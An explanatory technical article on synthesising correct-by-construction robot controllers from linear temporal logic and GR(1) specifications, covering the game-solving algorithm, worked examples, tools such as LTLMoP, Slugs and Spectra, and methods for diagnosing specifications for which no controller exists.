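# Synthesising safe robot controllers from temporal logic, and what to do when no controller exists

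## What a temporal logic specification says, and what it means for no controller to exist

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time, including what must always hold, what must never happen, and what must eventually happen. Engineers use it to write specifications, which describe a robot's task. A synthesis program takes a specification and tries to build a controller, the software that picks the robot's next action. If it succeeds, the controller is mathematically guaranteed to make the robot do what the specification requires. If no such controller exists, the program reports that, and someone has to work out why.

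### An order and its formula

In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) work through a small search task for a robot in a workspace of 12 regions. In English, the robot's instructions are to look for Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds him, it must turn on its camera and stay where it is. If he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search.

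Turning this into logic starts with a list of atomic propositions, statements that are simply true or false at each step. Here there are 14. Twelve of them, r1 to r12, give the robot's region, "camera" is true while the camera is on, and "nemo" is true while the sensor detects Nemo. The heart of the order then looks like this, with G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "at the next step":

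- G (X nemo ⇒ (X camera ∧ the region stays the same))
- G (X ¬nemo ⇒ X ¬camera)
- GF (r1 ∨ nemo) ∧ GF (r3 ∨ nemo) ∧ GF (r5 ∨ nemo) ∧ GF (r8 ∨ nemo)

The last line describes the search. GF means "again and again, for ever", so the robot must keep returning to each of the four regions, except that having Nemo in view counts as a visit. The full formula is much longer, but most of the rest is geography that people wouldn't think to mention in English, such as that a robot in region 1 can stay there or move to region 9, and that it is in exactly one region at a time. Software can generate those parts from a map.

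The proposition "nemo" is an input, which the robot senses but does not control. The controller chooses the values of the other 13 propositions, the outputs, which describe the region and the camera. The environment is whatever determines the inputs, including people, doors and any other robots in the building. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume that the sensors are perfect, so "nemo" is true exactly when Nemo is there to detect.

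### The operators

The logic in this example is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, an endless sequence of steps, each marked with the propositions that hold at that step. Endless traces suit a patrol, which has no natural last step. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, cared about time for the same reason. An operating system halts only when something abnormal happens, so its correctness can't be defined by its final result alone.

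LTL adds four main operators to the usual "not", "and", "or" and "if". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) define them for an office robot in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, and the examples here use their floor plan.

- X a ("next") holds if a is true at the next step. G (kitchen ⇒ X room) sends the robot to the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen.
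- a U b ("until") holds if b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that. ¬kitchen U charger keeps the robot out of the kitchen until it has reached the charger. It also obliges the robot to reach the charger at some point.
- F a ("eventually") holds if a is true now or at some later step. It is shorthand for "true U a".
- G a ("always") holds if a is true now and at every later step. It is shorthand for ¬F¬a. G wifi keeps the robot within range of the router.

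Nesting the operators G (always) and F (eventually) gives most of the patterns needed for robot tasks. GF kitchen means that the robot keeps returning to the kitchen forever, as on a patrol, FG charger means that it eventually stays at the charger for good, and G (request ⇒ F response) means that every request eventually gets a response.

Changing the order of the operators in a formula can change its meaning. In one example, Tumova and colleagues write "avoid the epoxy floor" as ¬G epoxy. Under their own definitions, that formula only rules out a robot that stays on the epoxy for ever, so a robot that drives across it every morning satisfies the formula. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy, but a synthesis program would have accepted either one.

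The meaning of "next" also depends on what counts as a step. If a new step begins whenever some proposition changes, the kitchen rule means that the next place the robot enters is the meeting room. If steps are samples at a fixed interval, the same formula requires the robot to be in the meeting room one sample after any sample taken in the kitchen, which may be physically impossible. LTL also has no clock, so a robot that waits a year to charge still satisfies F charger. This is one reason for signal temporal logic (STL), a related logic that works on real-valued signals and puts time bounds on its operators.

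### Safety, liveness and assumptions

Pnueli sorted the correctness of programs into invariance (a property holds throughout) and eventuality (one situation guarantees that another will follow). These are now usually called safety and liveness. A safety requirement such as G ¬epoxy rules something out, and a robot that breaks it does so at a definite step. Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* defines liveness to mean that execution eventually reaches some desirable state. No finite recording can show that a robot has violated GF kitchen, because the robot might still go to the kitchen after the recording ends.

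Most tasks need both a goal and a safety requirement. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, give the basic case as F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad, which requires the robot to reach the target and never enter the unsafe region. Without F Goal, a robot could satisfy the specification by never leaving its safe starting place.

A robot can achieve very little of this in an arbitrary world, so a specification for synthesis usually has the form "assumptions imply guarantees". The assumptions describe what the environment does, and the guarantees describe what the robot must do if the assumptions hold. Each side has initial conditions, safety parts and liveness parts. With some limits on the formulas inside, this is the GR(1) fragment of LTL, for which synthesis is tractable. In the Nemo task, the assumptions are that the robot does not detect Nemo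 at the start and that the sensor reading cannot change while the robot is outside regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. Under these assumptions, Nemo may never appear.

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. If the sensor reports Nemo in region 9, the assumptions are broken, so the formula is satisfied whatever the robot does, and the synthesised controller has no move for the situation. A stronger assumption therefore makes a controller easier to find but weakens its guarantee. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controller can itself prevent the environment from meeting a liveness assumption, and so satisfy the formula without ever reaching its own goal. The existence of a controller shows that the robot can satisfy the formula whatever the environment does, but the formula may not express what the designer intended.

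### A strategy against an opponent

If the robot is the only thing that changes, a plan is enough. Tumova and colleagues describe finding one as a search through a graph for a path followed by a loop. The robot follows the path once, then repeats the loop for ever, without having to sense its surroundings.

No fixed sequence of moves carries out the Nemo order, because whether the robot should stay or go depends on the sensor reading. The controller has to be a strategy, a rule that gives the next output for every situation that can arise. Spot's *ltlsynt*, a current synthesis tool, searches for a strategy in the form of a function from all the inputs so far, including the present one, to the next outputs. With this function, every infinite sequence of inputs must produce a trace that satisfies the formula.

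This is why researchers treat synthesis as a game. In the version that Kress-Gazit and colleagues use, the environment moves first at each step by setting the inputs, and the robot responds by setting the outputs. The robot wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification, and a controller is a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs the assumptions permit. The environment counts as an opponent even if nobody is trying to hinder the robot. If the assumptions allow a passer-by to shut a door, the controller has to cope with a shut door.

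The robot also has to choose without knowing later inputs. Suppose a lamp must be on exactly when a person will appear at the next step, G (lamp ⇔ X person). Many traces satisfy this formula, and a finished recording shows when the lamp should have been on, but no controller can guarantee the formula while running. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, says such a specification requires clairvoyance.

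### Two ways for a task to be impossible

A specification can therefore have no controller even when nothing in it is contradictory. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) distinguishes the two cases with a patrol task. If the rooms are not connected, the task is unsatisfiable, meaning the robot fails whatever happens around it. If the rooms are connected but someone can shut the door between them, the task is satisfiable but unrealizable. The robot can complete every round if the door is left open, but no controller can guarantee this because the assumptions allow the door to stay shut.

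Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2009) apply "unrealizable" to both cases, and to plain contradictions such as an order to go to region 1 and never leave region 4. Raman and Kress-Gazit use "unsynthesizable" as the general term and keep "unrealizable" for tasks that some environment can block. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If the task fails because two rooms have no door between them, for example, adding an assumption about doors won't help.

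They draw a second line, according to how the robot gets stuck. In a deadlock it reaches a state from which no next move satisfies the safety requirements. In a livelock it can go on making legal moves for ever, but one of its goals stays out of reach. The two distinctions cut across each other, and Raman and Kress-Gazit have an example for each combination:

| | Deadlock | Livelock |
|---|---|---|
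| **Unsatisfiable** | Start in the kitchen. Avoid the kitchen. | Start in the kitchen. Avoid one particular hallway. Keep visiting room r3, which lies beyond that hallway. |
| **Satisfiable but unrealizable** | Start in region r5. When sensing a person, do not be in r5. When sensing a person, stay where you are. | Start at the left end of the workspace. When sensing a person, do not be in r5. Keep visiting the goal, which lies beyond r5. |

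In the lower left case, the environment wins with its first move. A person appears while the robot is in r5, and the robot has no legal move because one rule requires it to be elsewhere at that step and the other requires it to stay. The two rules would not have conflicted if nobody had appeared. In the lower right case, the environment wins by keeping a person in view forever. The robot can move among the four regions on its side of r5 without breaking any safety rule, so an observer might take a long time to notice that it will never reach its destination.

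All four original specifications also require the robot to keep its camera on. This requirement doesn't contribute to any of the failures, which is easy to see among three or four rules but much harder among fifty.

### How the field got here

Computer scientists did not always distinguish "satisfiable" from "realizable". Pnueli dates the synthesis problem to 1965, when Alonzo Church asked whether one could decide if a circuit meeting a given input-output specification exists, and construct it if so. Michael Rabin solved the problem in 1969 with automata on infinite trees, and J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it the same year with infinite games. In 1977, Pnueli introduced temporal logic to the analysis of programs. His paper was about verification, i.e. proving properties of existing programs, but it briefly mentions robot-driving programs as systems to which the method should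 apply.

Around 1981 Pierre Wolper and E. Allen Emerson, working in different temporal logics, began studying synthesis from temporal specifications. Both concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable. That holds only if the environment cooperates fully, and under that assumption the patrol with the door would have counted as solved. At the end of the decade, researchers began to require that a controller succeed against every environment. The standard reference for this requirement is *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989). In the worst case, synthesis from full LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) reports that this discouraged researchers until around 2005, when research increased sharply.

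Roboticists took up the subject at about that time, apart from a few earlier efforts such as a 1995 controller for a walking robot. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, 2005) used model checkers, programs built for verification, to find discrete plans that satisfy a formula, and then turned the plans into continuous motion. These were still plans in the sense above. Two years later, *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) added sensors and a class of permitted environments, so the robot needed a strategy.

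### When synthesis fails

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that a designer's first specification is often unrealizable, in many cases because it omits assumptions about the environment.

The 2009 paper by Kress-Gazit and colleagues describes a problem that arose in writing one of its own examples, in which a robot has to herd dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points across 35 regions, under ten rules. In the original version, one rule told the robot to start herding a cat unless it was already herding a mouse. Another told it to start herding any dog it sensed unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. Synthesis produced no controller. The paper calls the rules inconsistent, but in the narrower vocabulary they seem unrealizable rather than unsatisfiable,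 because the robot could obey all ten if a dog and a cat were never in view at once.

The designers first needed to diagnose which few rules clash and in what circumstances. With ten rules, a person can do this by reading them. Algorithms can do it for larger specifications, and many start from a counterstrategy, which is a rule for the environment's behaviour that defeats every possible controller.

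The next step is repair. Kress-Gazit and colleagues weakened a guarantee, so that the robot need not start herding a cat if it also senses a dog. The other standard method is to strengthen the assumptions. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) does this for a device that shares a resource between two processes. It would also work for the robot waiting outside r5. If we assume GF ¬person, meaning that the view is clear infinitely often, the robot can wait next door and go through at the first clear step. A synthesis program can't check whether that assumption is true of the real corridor. Tumova and colleagues also mention giving the robot new skills. For example, a robot that could open doors would be less hindered by people shutting them.

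Sometimes neither change is acceptable, because the requirement is too important to weaken and nobody can justify stronger assumptions about the environment. The remaining option is for the automatic controller to drive wherever it can guarantee the specification and hand over to a person before it reaches a situation where it cannot. The person needs enough warning to act, so the controller must also guarantee a minimum warning time.

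## Writing the specification and computing a controller

In their Nemo paper, Kress-Gazit and colleagues follow a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Divide the workspace into regions.
2. Name the robot's sensors and actions as propositions.
3. Write formulas for the initial conditions, safety and liveness of both the environment and the robot.
4. Run a synthesis program, which either returns an automaton (a finite set of states with rules for moving between them) or reports that none exists.
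5. Link each move of the automaton to a motion controller that can carry it out.

### Regions and propositions

A synthesis program needs a finite list of true-or-false facts, but a robot's position changes continuously. The first two steps therefore build a discrete abstraction, a finite description of the robot and its surroundings that leaves out whatever the task doesn't depend on. Kress-Gazit and colleagues treat the robot as a point whose velocity the controller sets directly. They divide the workspace into convex polygons that cover the floor without overlapping. Proposition r5, for example, is true while the point is inside polygon 5.

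Sensor outputs also have to be true or false. A thermometer can detect whether the temperature is above a threshold, and vision software can detect whether Nemo is in view. Actions are things the robot can switch on and off at any time, such as a camera. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe each proposition as the binary state of a low-level "black box", so the specification includes whether the camera is on but not how it works.

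This treatment suits a camera better than a gripper, which takes time to close and may miss. For such skills, Conner and colleagues use one output to start the skill and several inputs to report how it ended, for example "completed" or "failure". Their specifications assume that exactly one report arrives at the next step. A step therefore lasts as long as the skill does, and the environment determines whether each attempt succeeds. Yin and colleagues generalise this idea: a command leads from a state to a set of possible next states, and the environment determines which one occurs. The set can represent an inaccurate motor, people walking about, or a place whose contents the robot hasn't seen yet.

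### The six parts of a GR(1) specification

The third step is to write the initial, safety and liveness parts for each side. The table shows the form GR(1) allows for each part and what that part contains in the Nemo task.

| | Assumptions about the environment | Guarantees by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial** | A condition on the inputs. Nemo is not in view: ¬nemo | A condition on inputs and outputs. The robot is in region 1, 2 or 3 and its camera is off. |
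| **Safety** | G ψ, where ψ can mention the current step and the next inputs. Outside the four search regions the reading cannot change: G ((¬r1 ∧ ¬r3 ∧ ¬r5 ∧ ¬r8) ⇒ (X nemo ⇔ nemo)) | G ψ, where ψ can also mention the next outputs. From region 1 the robot stays or moves to region 9: G (r1 ⇒ (X r1 ∨ X r9)) |
| **Liveness** | GF ψ, where ψ describes a single step. The Nemo task needs none, so the entry is GF true. | GF ψ, where ψ describes a single step. GF (r1 ∨ nemo), and the same for regions 3, 5 and 8 |

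The safety row is asymmetric because the environment moves first at each step. The robot can respond to the next inputs, but an assumption can't make those inputs depend on the robot's next move.

### Why not use all of LTL?

Designers accept this form because synthesis from arbitrary LTL takes so much computation. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, attribute this to two translations. The standard method first turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts it if the machine visits certain marked states infinitely often. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. It is also nondeterministic, meaning it can have several possible moves at a step and accepts the trace if some series of choices satisfies the acceptance condition. To check FG charger, for example, the automaton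 has to guess the step from which the robot stays at the charger forever.

The automaton's guesses do no harm when the whole trace is available, but in a game the right guess may depend on inputs that haven't arrived yet. The method therefore converts the automaton into a deterministic one, which can make it exponentially larger again. LTL realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can decide it in doubly exponential time, but none can avoid such growth in the worst case. When n is 10, the value of 2^(2^n) already has 309 digits.

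GR(1) formulas need neither translation, because each safety formula already describes the legal single steps and each liveness formula names a set of states to visit infinitely often. A designer can add more complicated requirements as deterministic automata, whose states are encoded in extra variables in the specification. For example, the requirement that every request eventually gets a response, G (request ⇒ F response), isn't in GR(1) form, but it can be expressed with one extra bit, "pending", which becomes true when a request arrives without a response and false at the next response. The requirement is then GF ¬pending. Each addition multiplies the number of possible states, so adding many can still make the specification too large to handle.

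GR(1) cannot express requirements that have no deterministic Büchi automaton, such as FG charger. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that a specification can still require the robot to stay at the charger from the step after a particular event, but not from some unspecified future step. Bloem and colleagues add that GR(1) excludes Streett conditions, which are collections of separate requirements of the form GF p ⇒ GF q. The loss seems modest in practice. Maoz and Ringert (2019) report in *Spectra* that GR(1) covers most of the patterns in a well-known catalogue of LTL specifications, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues could express or translate most of the robot tasks they came across.

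### The game

The synthesis program treats the six parts as the rules of a game in which each state assigns true or false to every proposition. The 14 propositions of the Nemo task have 16,384 possible assignments, but only 16 can occur under the rules. In 12 of these, the robot is somewhere in the workspace and Nemo is out of view. In the other four, Nemo is in view in one of the search regions. The camera adds no further states because it is on exactly when Nemo is in view.

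The environment's moves must satisfy its safety assumptions, and the robot's replies must satisfy its safety guarantees. A player with no legal move loses. If play continues forever, the robot wins when it meets all its liveness guarantees or the environment violates a liveness assumption.

These rules are slightly stricter than the plain implication "assumptions imply guarantees". An example from Bloem and colleagues, recast here as a switch and a lamp, shows the difference. The environment is assumed to keep the switch on and to make the switch and lamp match infinitely often. The robot must make the lamp match the switch at every step and turn the lamp off infinitely often. It can't do both while the switch stays on. Yet a controller that always sets the lamp to the opposite of the switch satisfies the plain implication. It breaks the robot's safety rule at every step, but it also prevents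 the switch and lamp from ever matching, so an assumption fails and the implication is true.

This trick doesn't work in the game, because the robot has to obey its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has obeyed its safety assumptions, whether or not the liveness assumptions hold. Bloem and colleagues call this strict realizability, and argue that a designer would rather learn that the lamp specification is unrealizable than get a controller that uses the trick. But a robot can still sometimes block a liveness assumption using only legal moves.

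### Looking one step ahead

The algorithm that solves the game uses one basic operation, the controllable predecessor. For any set of states S,

Pre(S) = the states from which, for every next input the environment may choose, the robot has a legal output that leads into S.

Because "for every" comes before "has", the robot's output can depend on the input it has just seen. If even one possible input leaves the robot with no output that leads into S, the state is not in Pre(S).

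Pre(S) covers only one step, but the specification covers endless play, so the algorithm applies Pre repeatedly until the result stops changing. A set that a calculation returns unchanged is called a fixed point. Starting from the empty set and adding states gives the least fixed point, written μ, while starting from all the states and removing some gives the greatest, written ν.

### Three nested loops

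Suppose first that the robot only has to reach a goal once. The algorithm starts with the goal states, adds the states from which the robot can guarantee reaching the goal in one step, then those from which it can do so in two, and so on until there is nothing left to add. This computes a least fixed point over a set Y. Each round adds a layer of states to Y, and a state's layer number is the most steps the environment can make the robot take to reach the goal.

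A patrolling robot has to reach its goals again and again, so it must not get stuck after reaching one. An outer loop ensures this by keeping a set Z of states that might be winning, which initially contains every state. The algorithm runs the Y loop, but counts a goal state only if the robot can go from there to another state in Z. It then removes from Z every state that the Y loop didn't reach, which may disqualify some goal states, and runs the Y loop again. When Z stops shrinking, the robot can reach the goal from every state in Z and still be in Z afterwards. With several goals, there is one such set for each, and reaching goal 1 counts only if the robot can continue towards goal 2. After the last goal, the robot returns to the first.

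The liveness assumptions need a third loop, inside the other two. Suppose the robot is waiting for a door to open, and the specification assumes that the door is open infinitely often. The robot isn't getting closer to its goal, so the Y loop alone would treat it as stuck. But if the door stays shut forever, the assumption is false and the robot wins anyway. The innermost loop therefore looks for the largest set X in which the robot can stay as long as the assumed event doesn't happen. It starts with many candidate states and removes those from which the environment can force the robot out of the set without letting it make progress or causing the event.

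Put together, the calculation for goal j is

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (goalⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬assumedᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ],

with the greatest fixed point over all the sets Z on the outside. The symbol ⋁ᵢ means that the algorithm tries each liveness assumption i in turn and combines the results. Inside the brackets, a state qualifies if the robot is at goal j and can carry on towards the next goal, if it can force a step closer to goal j, or if assumed event i is not happening and the robot can stay in X. In the program that Bloem and colleagues print, the whole calculation takes about twenty lines.

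### A worked example

The smallest interesting case has one input, x, and one output, y, with the guarantees G (¬x ⇒ ¬y) and GF y. If x means "the doorway is clear" and y means "the robot is in the doorway", then the robot must never be in the doorway when the doorway isn't clear, and must be there infinitely often.

The safety guarantee rules out one of the four assignments, which leaves three legal states:

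- A: x false, y false (doorway blocked, robot outside)
- B: x true, y false (doorway clear, robot outside)
- C: x true, y true (doorway clear, robot in it)

The environment can choose either value of x at any time. If it chooses false, the robot has to go to A. If it chooses true, the robot can go to B or C. Pre(S) therefore contains all three states if S contains A and at least one of B and C. Otherwise it is empty.

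C is the only goal state. The table shows what the algorithm computes under two different liveness assumptions.

| | Assumption GF x | Assumption GF ¬x |
|---|---|---|
| States where the assumed event is not happening | A | B, C |
| Z at the start | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Y after one round | A, C | C |
| Y after two rounds | A, B, C | C |
| Z after one outer round | A, B, C | C |
| Z after two outer rounds | A, B, C | none |

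In the first case, GF x, C is in Y from the start because it is the goal. A is in Y because the robot can wait there while x is false and go to C as soon as x is true. B is added in the second round because the robot can get from B to A or C whatever the environment does. No state is removed from Z, so the robot wins from every legal state. The controller sets y equal to x, so the robot enters the doorway whenever it is clear and stays out otherwise.

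Under GF ¬x, waiting counts in the robot's favour only in states where x is true. The robot can't be sure of staying in those states, because the environment can set x to false at any moment. The innermost loop therefore discards B, and Y never grows beyond the goal state C. The next outer round removes C too, because the environment can move play from C to A, and the robot can't force a return from there. So the robot can't guarantee a win from any state. The environment wins by holding x false for ever, which satisfies the assumption GF ¬x and keeps the robot out of the doorway.

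### From winning states to a controller, and the cost

So far the algorithm has only computed the states from which the robot can win. To get a controller, it also saves the layers of Y and the sets X as it computes them. Beyond the current state, the controller only needs to store a counter that records which goal the robot is heading for. At that goal, the controller advances the counter and moves to any winning state. Elsewhere it moves to a lower layer if it can, and otherwise stays in the set X where one of the assumed events isn't happening. If the counter keeps advancing, the robot keeps visiting all its goals. If the counter stops for good, the robot eventually waits forever for an assumed event that never happens, so the environment has broken a liveness assumption.

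Bloem and colleagues show that the algorithm needs O(nm|Σ|²) applications of Pre, where m is the number of liveness assumptions, n is the number of liveness guarantees and Σ is the set of possible states. A straightforward version of the three loops would be cubic in |Σ|, but the algorithm avoids this by starting each inner loop from earlier results. The cubic figure that Kress-Gazit and colleagues quote comes from an earlier analysis.

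The amount of computation is thus polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of propositions, since each new proposition doubles it. Most programs therefore work on whole sets of states at once, storing each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that represents a true-or-false function compactly if the function is regular enough. How well this works is hard to predict. Bloem and colleagues made one specification much easier to synthesise by adding a variable, and Conner and colleagues also found that the number of propositions does not reliably predict how much computation is needed.

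The specification was for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection on a chip. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Checking whether a controller existed took a small part of this time, and constructing the strategy took most of the rest. For ten devices, the circuit was about a hundred times larger than one designed by hand. The team could not explain why nine devices took longer than ten.

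### Connecting the automaton to the motors

An automaton for the Nemo task can specify a move between neighbouring regions, such as from region 1 to region 9, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a separate motion controller to carry out each move. The controller maps the region's polygon onto a disc, solves an equation there to get a smooth slope towards the right exit, and maps the slope back to the polygon. Wherever the robot starts in the region, it leaves through that exit without touching any other region on the way. A robot that steers like a car needs different motion controllers, but the automaton can stay the same if those controllers guarantee the same behaviour.

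While the robot is running, the program repeatedly reads the sensors, looks up the next state of the automaton, and runs the motion controller for the region that state requires. When the robot crosses the border, the program changes the state and switches the actions on or off. If the robot turns up in any region other than the old or new one, the program stops with an error. In the group's 2007 version, the robot used its sensors only on entering a region, but in the 2009 version it can react while crossing one.

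Timing remains a weak point. In the game, all the outputs change together, but on the robot, a camera switches on immediately while driving across a room takes time. The program waits for the robot to enter the new region before it changes the actions, so an action can lag behind the sensor reading that triggered it.

The herding task shows the full method on a larger problem. The robot leads dogs by showing a bone, cats by trailing yarn and mice by playing a flute. To save propositions, the designers encoded the 35 regions in six bits. When the robot is leading a dog, liveness guarantees such as GF (r1 ∨ ¬bone) make it take the dog to the dogs' meeting point in region 1. In a sample run, the robot delivers a cat while ignoring the dogs it passes, and then collects a dog. On the way it meets a mouse and leads both animals, which the rules allow. On a desktop computer of the time, synthesising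 automata of a few hundred states took a few seconds, and synthesising one of 50,000 states took about an hour.

Later projects have combined automata with other components. *Reactive Locomotion Decision-Making and Robust Motion Planning* (2021) describes a two-legged walking robot for which LTL synthesis makes the high-level decisions and an optimiser plans whole-body movements. A behaviour tree, which is a branching structure of checks and actions, sits between the two and handles disturbances that occur mid-step.

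Conner and colleagues (2026) synthesised a controller for a simulated household robot that has to fetch butter from a closed fridge and bread from a closed pantry, and put both on the dining table. Opening, moving, grabbing and placing can each fail, so the controller needs a response to every failure. The controller had 46 states, which the group's software reduced to 27 by merging states that behave identically. The same software produced controllers for a real quadcopter flying through a course of four gates. When the system that tracks the drone's position dropped out during flights, the controller followed its failure branch.

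### Tools

Kress-Gazit and colleagues built their method on an existing synthesis algorithm, and later researchers have packaged the steps differently. LTLMoP covers the whole process for robots. It accepts specifications in temporal logic or restricted English, produces a controller that combines the automaton with continuous motion, and helps run it.

Slugs, a stand-alone GR(1) synthesis program based on BDDs, focuses on the fourth step. It includes an interactive debugger for specifications and is designed so that researchers can alter the algorithm by extending one main class. Conner and colleagues use it in a larger pipeline for the Robot Operating System (ROS 2), a widely used framework for robot software.

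Spectra, by Maoz and Ringert, offers more help with writing the specification. Its core language contains little besides the six parts of GR(1), but Spectra adds bounded integers, arithmetic, and ready-made patterns such as "every request gets a response". It also adds monitors, which are named variables that record something about the past, like the "pending" bit above. The Spectra tools translate these additions into the core language, then synthesise the controller and run it. They can also analyse unrealizable specifications.

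### What the proof covers and what it takes on trust

Bloem and colleagues prove that the robot wins the game exactly when the strict form of the specification is realizable, and that the automaton extracted from the winning states satisfies that form. The proof covers every sequence of inputs that the assumptions allow, including those nobody tested. But it is a proof about propositions, and it applies to a robot only if several other conditions hold.

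The abstraction has to match the physical world. If the map shows a passage between regions 1 and 9 where there is actually a wall, the robot can't get through even though the automaton is correct. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' guarantee extends to continuous motion because their motion controllers reproduce the automaton's moves exactly. Yin and colleagues point out that the abstraction may be only approximate for more complicated machines. Someone then also has to show that the error is too small to take the robot into a region it should avoid.

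The sensor readings also have to be correct, because the proof only covers how the controller responds to them. The quadcopter's controller responds correctly to whatever outcome the flight software reports, but if position tracking degrades without failing completely, the software may report a success that didn't happen. Conner and colleagues leave this problem, and the reliability of the individual skills, to the flight software. They put a time limit on every skill, so a skill that hangs eventually counts as a failure. The drone also has independent safety monitors that can react to lost tracking or a large deviation from the planned path.

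Finally, the specification has to contain everything the designer wants. Maoz and Ringert gave a Lego forklift five requirements, which included avoiding obstacles, delivering cargo again and again, and stopping when someone presses the emergency button. None of them prohibited lifting again while loaded, so the synthesised controller ordered the fork to lift when it had already lifted its cargo, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. They then added a monitor that records whether the forklift is loaded, and a guarantee that it never lifts when loaded and never drops when empty.

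## Finding which requirements conflict

Synthesis programs often report that no controller exists without giving a reason. Designers usually look for the reason by finding an unrealizable core, which is a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together. If any one guarantee in the core is dropped, a controller can meet the rest. Diagnosis starts with identifying how the task fails, because that partly determines how to find a core.

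### What kind of failure is it?

In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a series of tests for finding conflicting requirements, which they built into LTLMoP. The early tests take little computation because they look for contradictions within a single step or between neighbouring steps. LTLMoP checks whether any assignment satisfies the robot's initial conditions, then whether any satisfies them together with the safety guarantees, and then whether the robot could ever legally enter and leave a state that meets each goal. A specification that contains both "never be on the porch" and "keep visiting the porch" fails the last of these tests.

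Other contradictions take several steps to develop. To find deadlocks, the program starts with the states in which some input leaves the robot without a legal reply. It then adds the states from which the environment can force the robot into that set, and repeats until the set stops growing. If the set includes a starting state, the environment can deadlock the robot. The task is unsatisfiable if every sequence of inputs leads to a deadlock. If only some do, the task is unrealizable but may still be satisfiable.

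If the environment can't force a deadlock, the failure is a livelock, and the program looks for the goal that the robot can't keep reaching. It starts with no goals and adds them one at a time until synthesis fails. The result can depend on the order, because if two goals conflict, the program reports whichever it added second.

One example is a robot that plays hide-and-seek by switching between counting, seeking and hiding. It starts hiding once it has found the other player, stops counting when it hears a whistle, and must never count and hide at the same time. The tests classify this specification as unrealizable, with a deadlock. If the sensor detects the other player before the whistle, while the robot is still counting, the robot has to start hiding but cannot stop counting.

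Tools differ in how they distinguish unsatisfiable specifications from unrealizable ones. *Debugging Formal Specifications with Simplified Counterstrategies* (Könighofer, 2009) calls a specification satisfiable if some trace meets all the guarantees or breaks an assumption. By that definition, a specification that requires a robot to patrol two rooms with no door between them is satisfiable if it includes any assumption that can be broken.

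These tests narrow the problem down to a group of requirements, such as all the safety guarantees, or all of them plus one goal. In a large specification, that group can still contain dozens of sentences, most of them irrelevant.

### Unsatisfiable tasks

When a task is unsatisfiable, a SAT solver can find the sentences that conflict. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula without temporal operators. If there are none, many solvers can return a minimal core, a set of clauses that cannot all be true together but can be if any one is removed. Another minimal core of the same formula may have fewer clauses.

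A SAT solver can't process "always" or "eventually", so Raman and Kress-Gazit unroll the specification over a fixed number of steps, d. They copy each proposition for each step and write out the safety guarantees for every step. For example, G ¬kitchen becomes ¬kitchen₀ ∧ ¬kitchen₁ ∧ ¬kitchen₂ and so on. The program records which sentence produced each clause, so it can translate the solver's core back into sentences.

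For the robot that must start in the kitchen and also avoid it, the unrolled formula already contains kitchen₀ and ¬kitchen₀ at depth 0. The solver returns those two clauses, which map back to the two conflicting sentences, and leaves out the requirement to keep the camera on. For a deadlock like this one, the program can increase the depth until the solver finds a contradiction, which is certain to happen eventually.

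Livelocks are harder because the core can miss the real conflict when the depth is too small. In the hallway example, the robot has to get from the kitchen to room r3 without using the hallway that leads there. The program adds a clause that puts the robot in r3 at step d, which makes the formula contradictory at every depth. But the robot can't reach r3 in three steps even if it may use the hallway, so at such a small depth the solver can derive the contradiction from distance alone and return a core that points to the map and omits the hallway ban. At greater depths, the robot would have enough steps to reach r3 through the hallway, and the core maps back to the start, the hallway ban and the goal.

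The solver's output doesn't indicate when a core is useless. A depth equal to the number of possible states is always sufficient, but 20 propositions allow more than a million states. Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient way to find the smallest sufficient depth and use 15 steps for most of their examples. A realizability check would expose a useless core. In the kitchen example, it would show that a robot can start in the kitchen, follow the map and keep visiting r3 if those are its only requirements.

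### Counterstrategies

Unrolling alone doesn't find the conflict when a task is satisfiable but unrealizable, because some inputs let the robot succeed and the unrolled formula therefore has a solution. The program would have to check every input sequence separately, and even a single true-or-false sensor has 2^d sequences of length d. A counterstrategy supplies the inputs that make the robot fail.

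A counterstrategy is a finite-state machine that chooses the environment's inputs. Each state specifies the next input, the robot's legal replies and the state each reply leads to. A label on each state records which goal the environment is currently blocking. Whatever the robot does, it either runs out of legal replies or continues forever with every assumption satisfied and at least one goal reached only finitely often.

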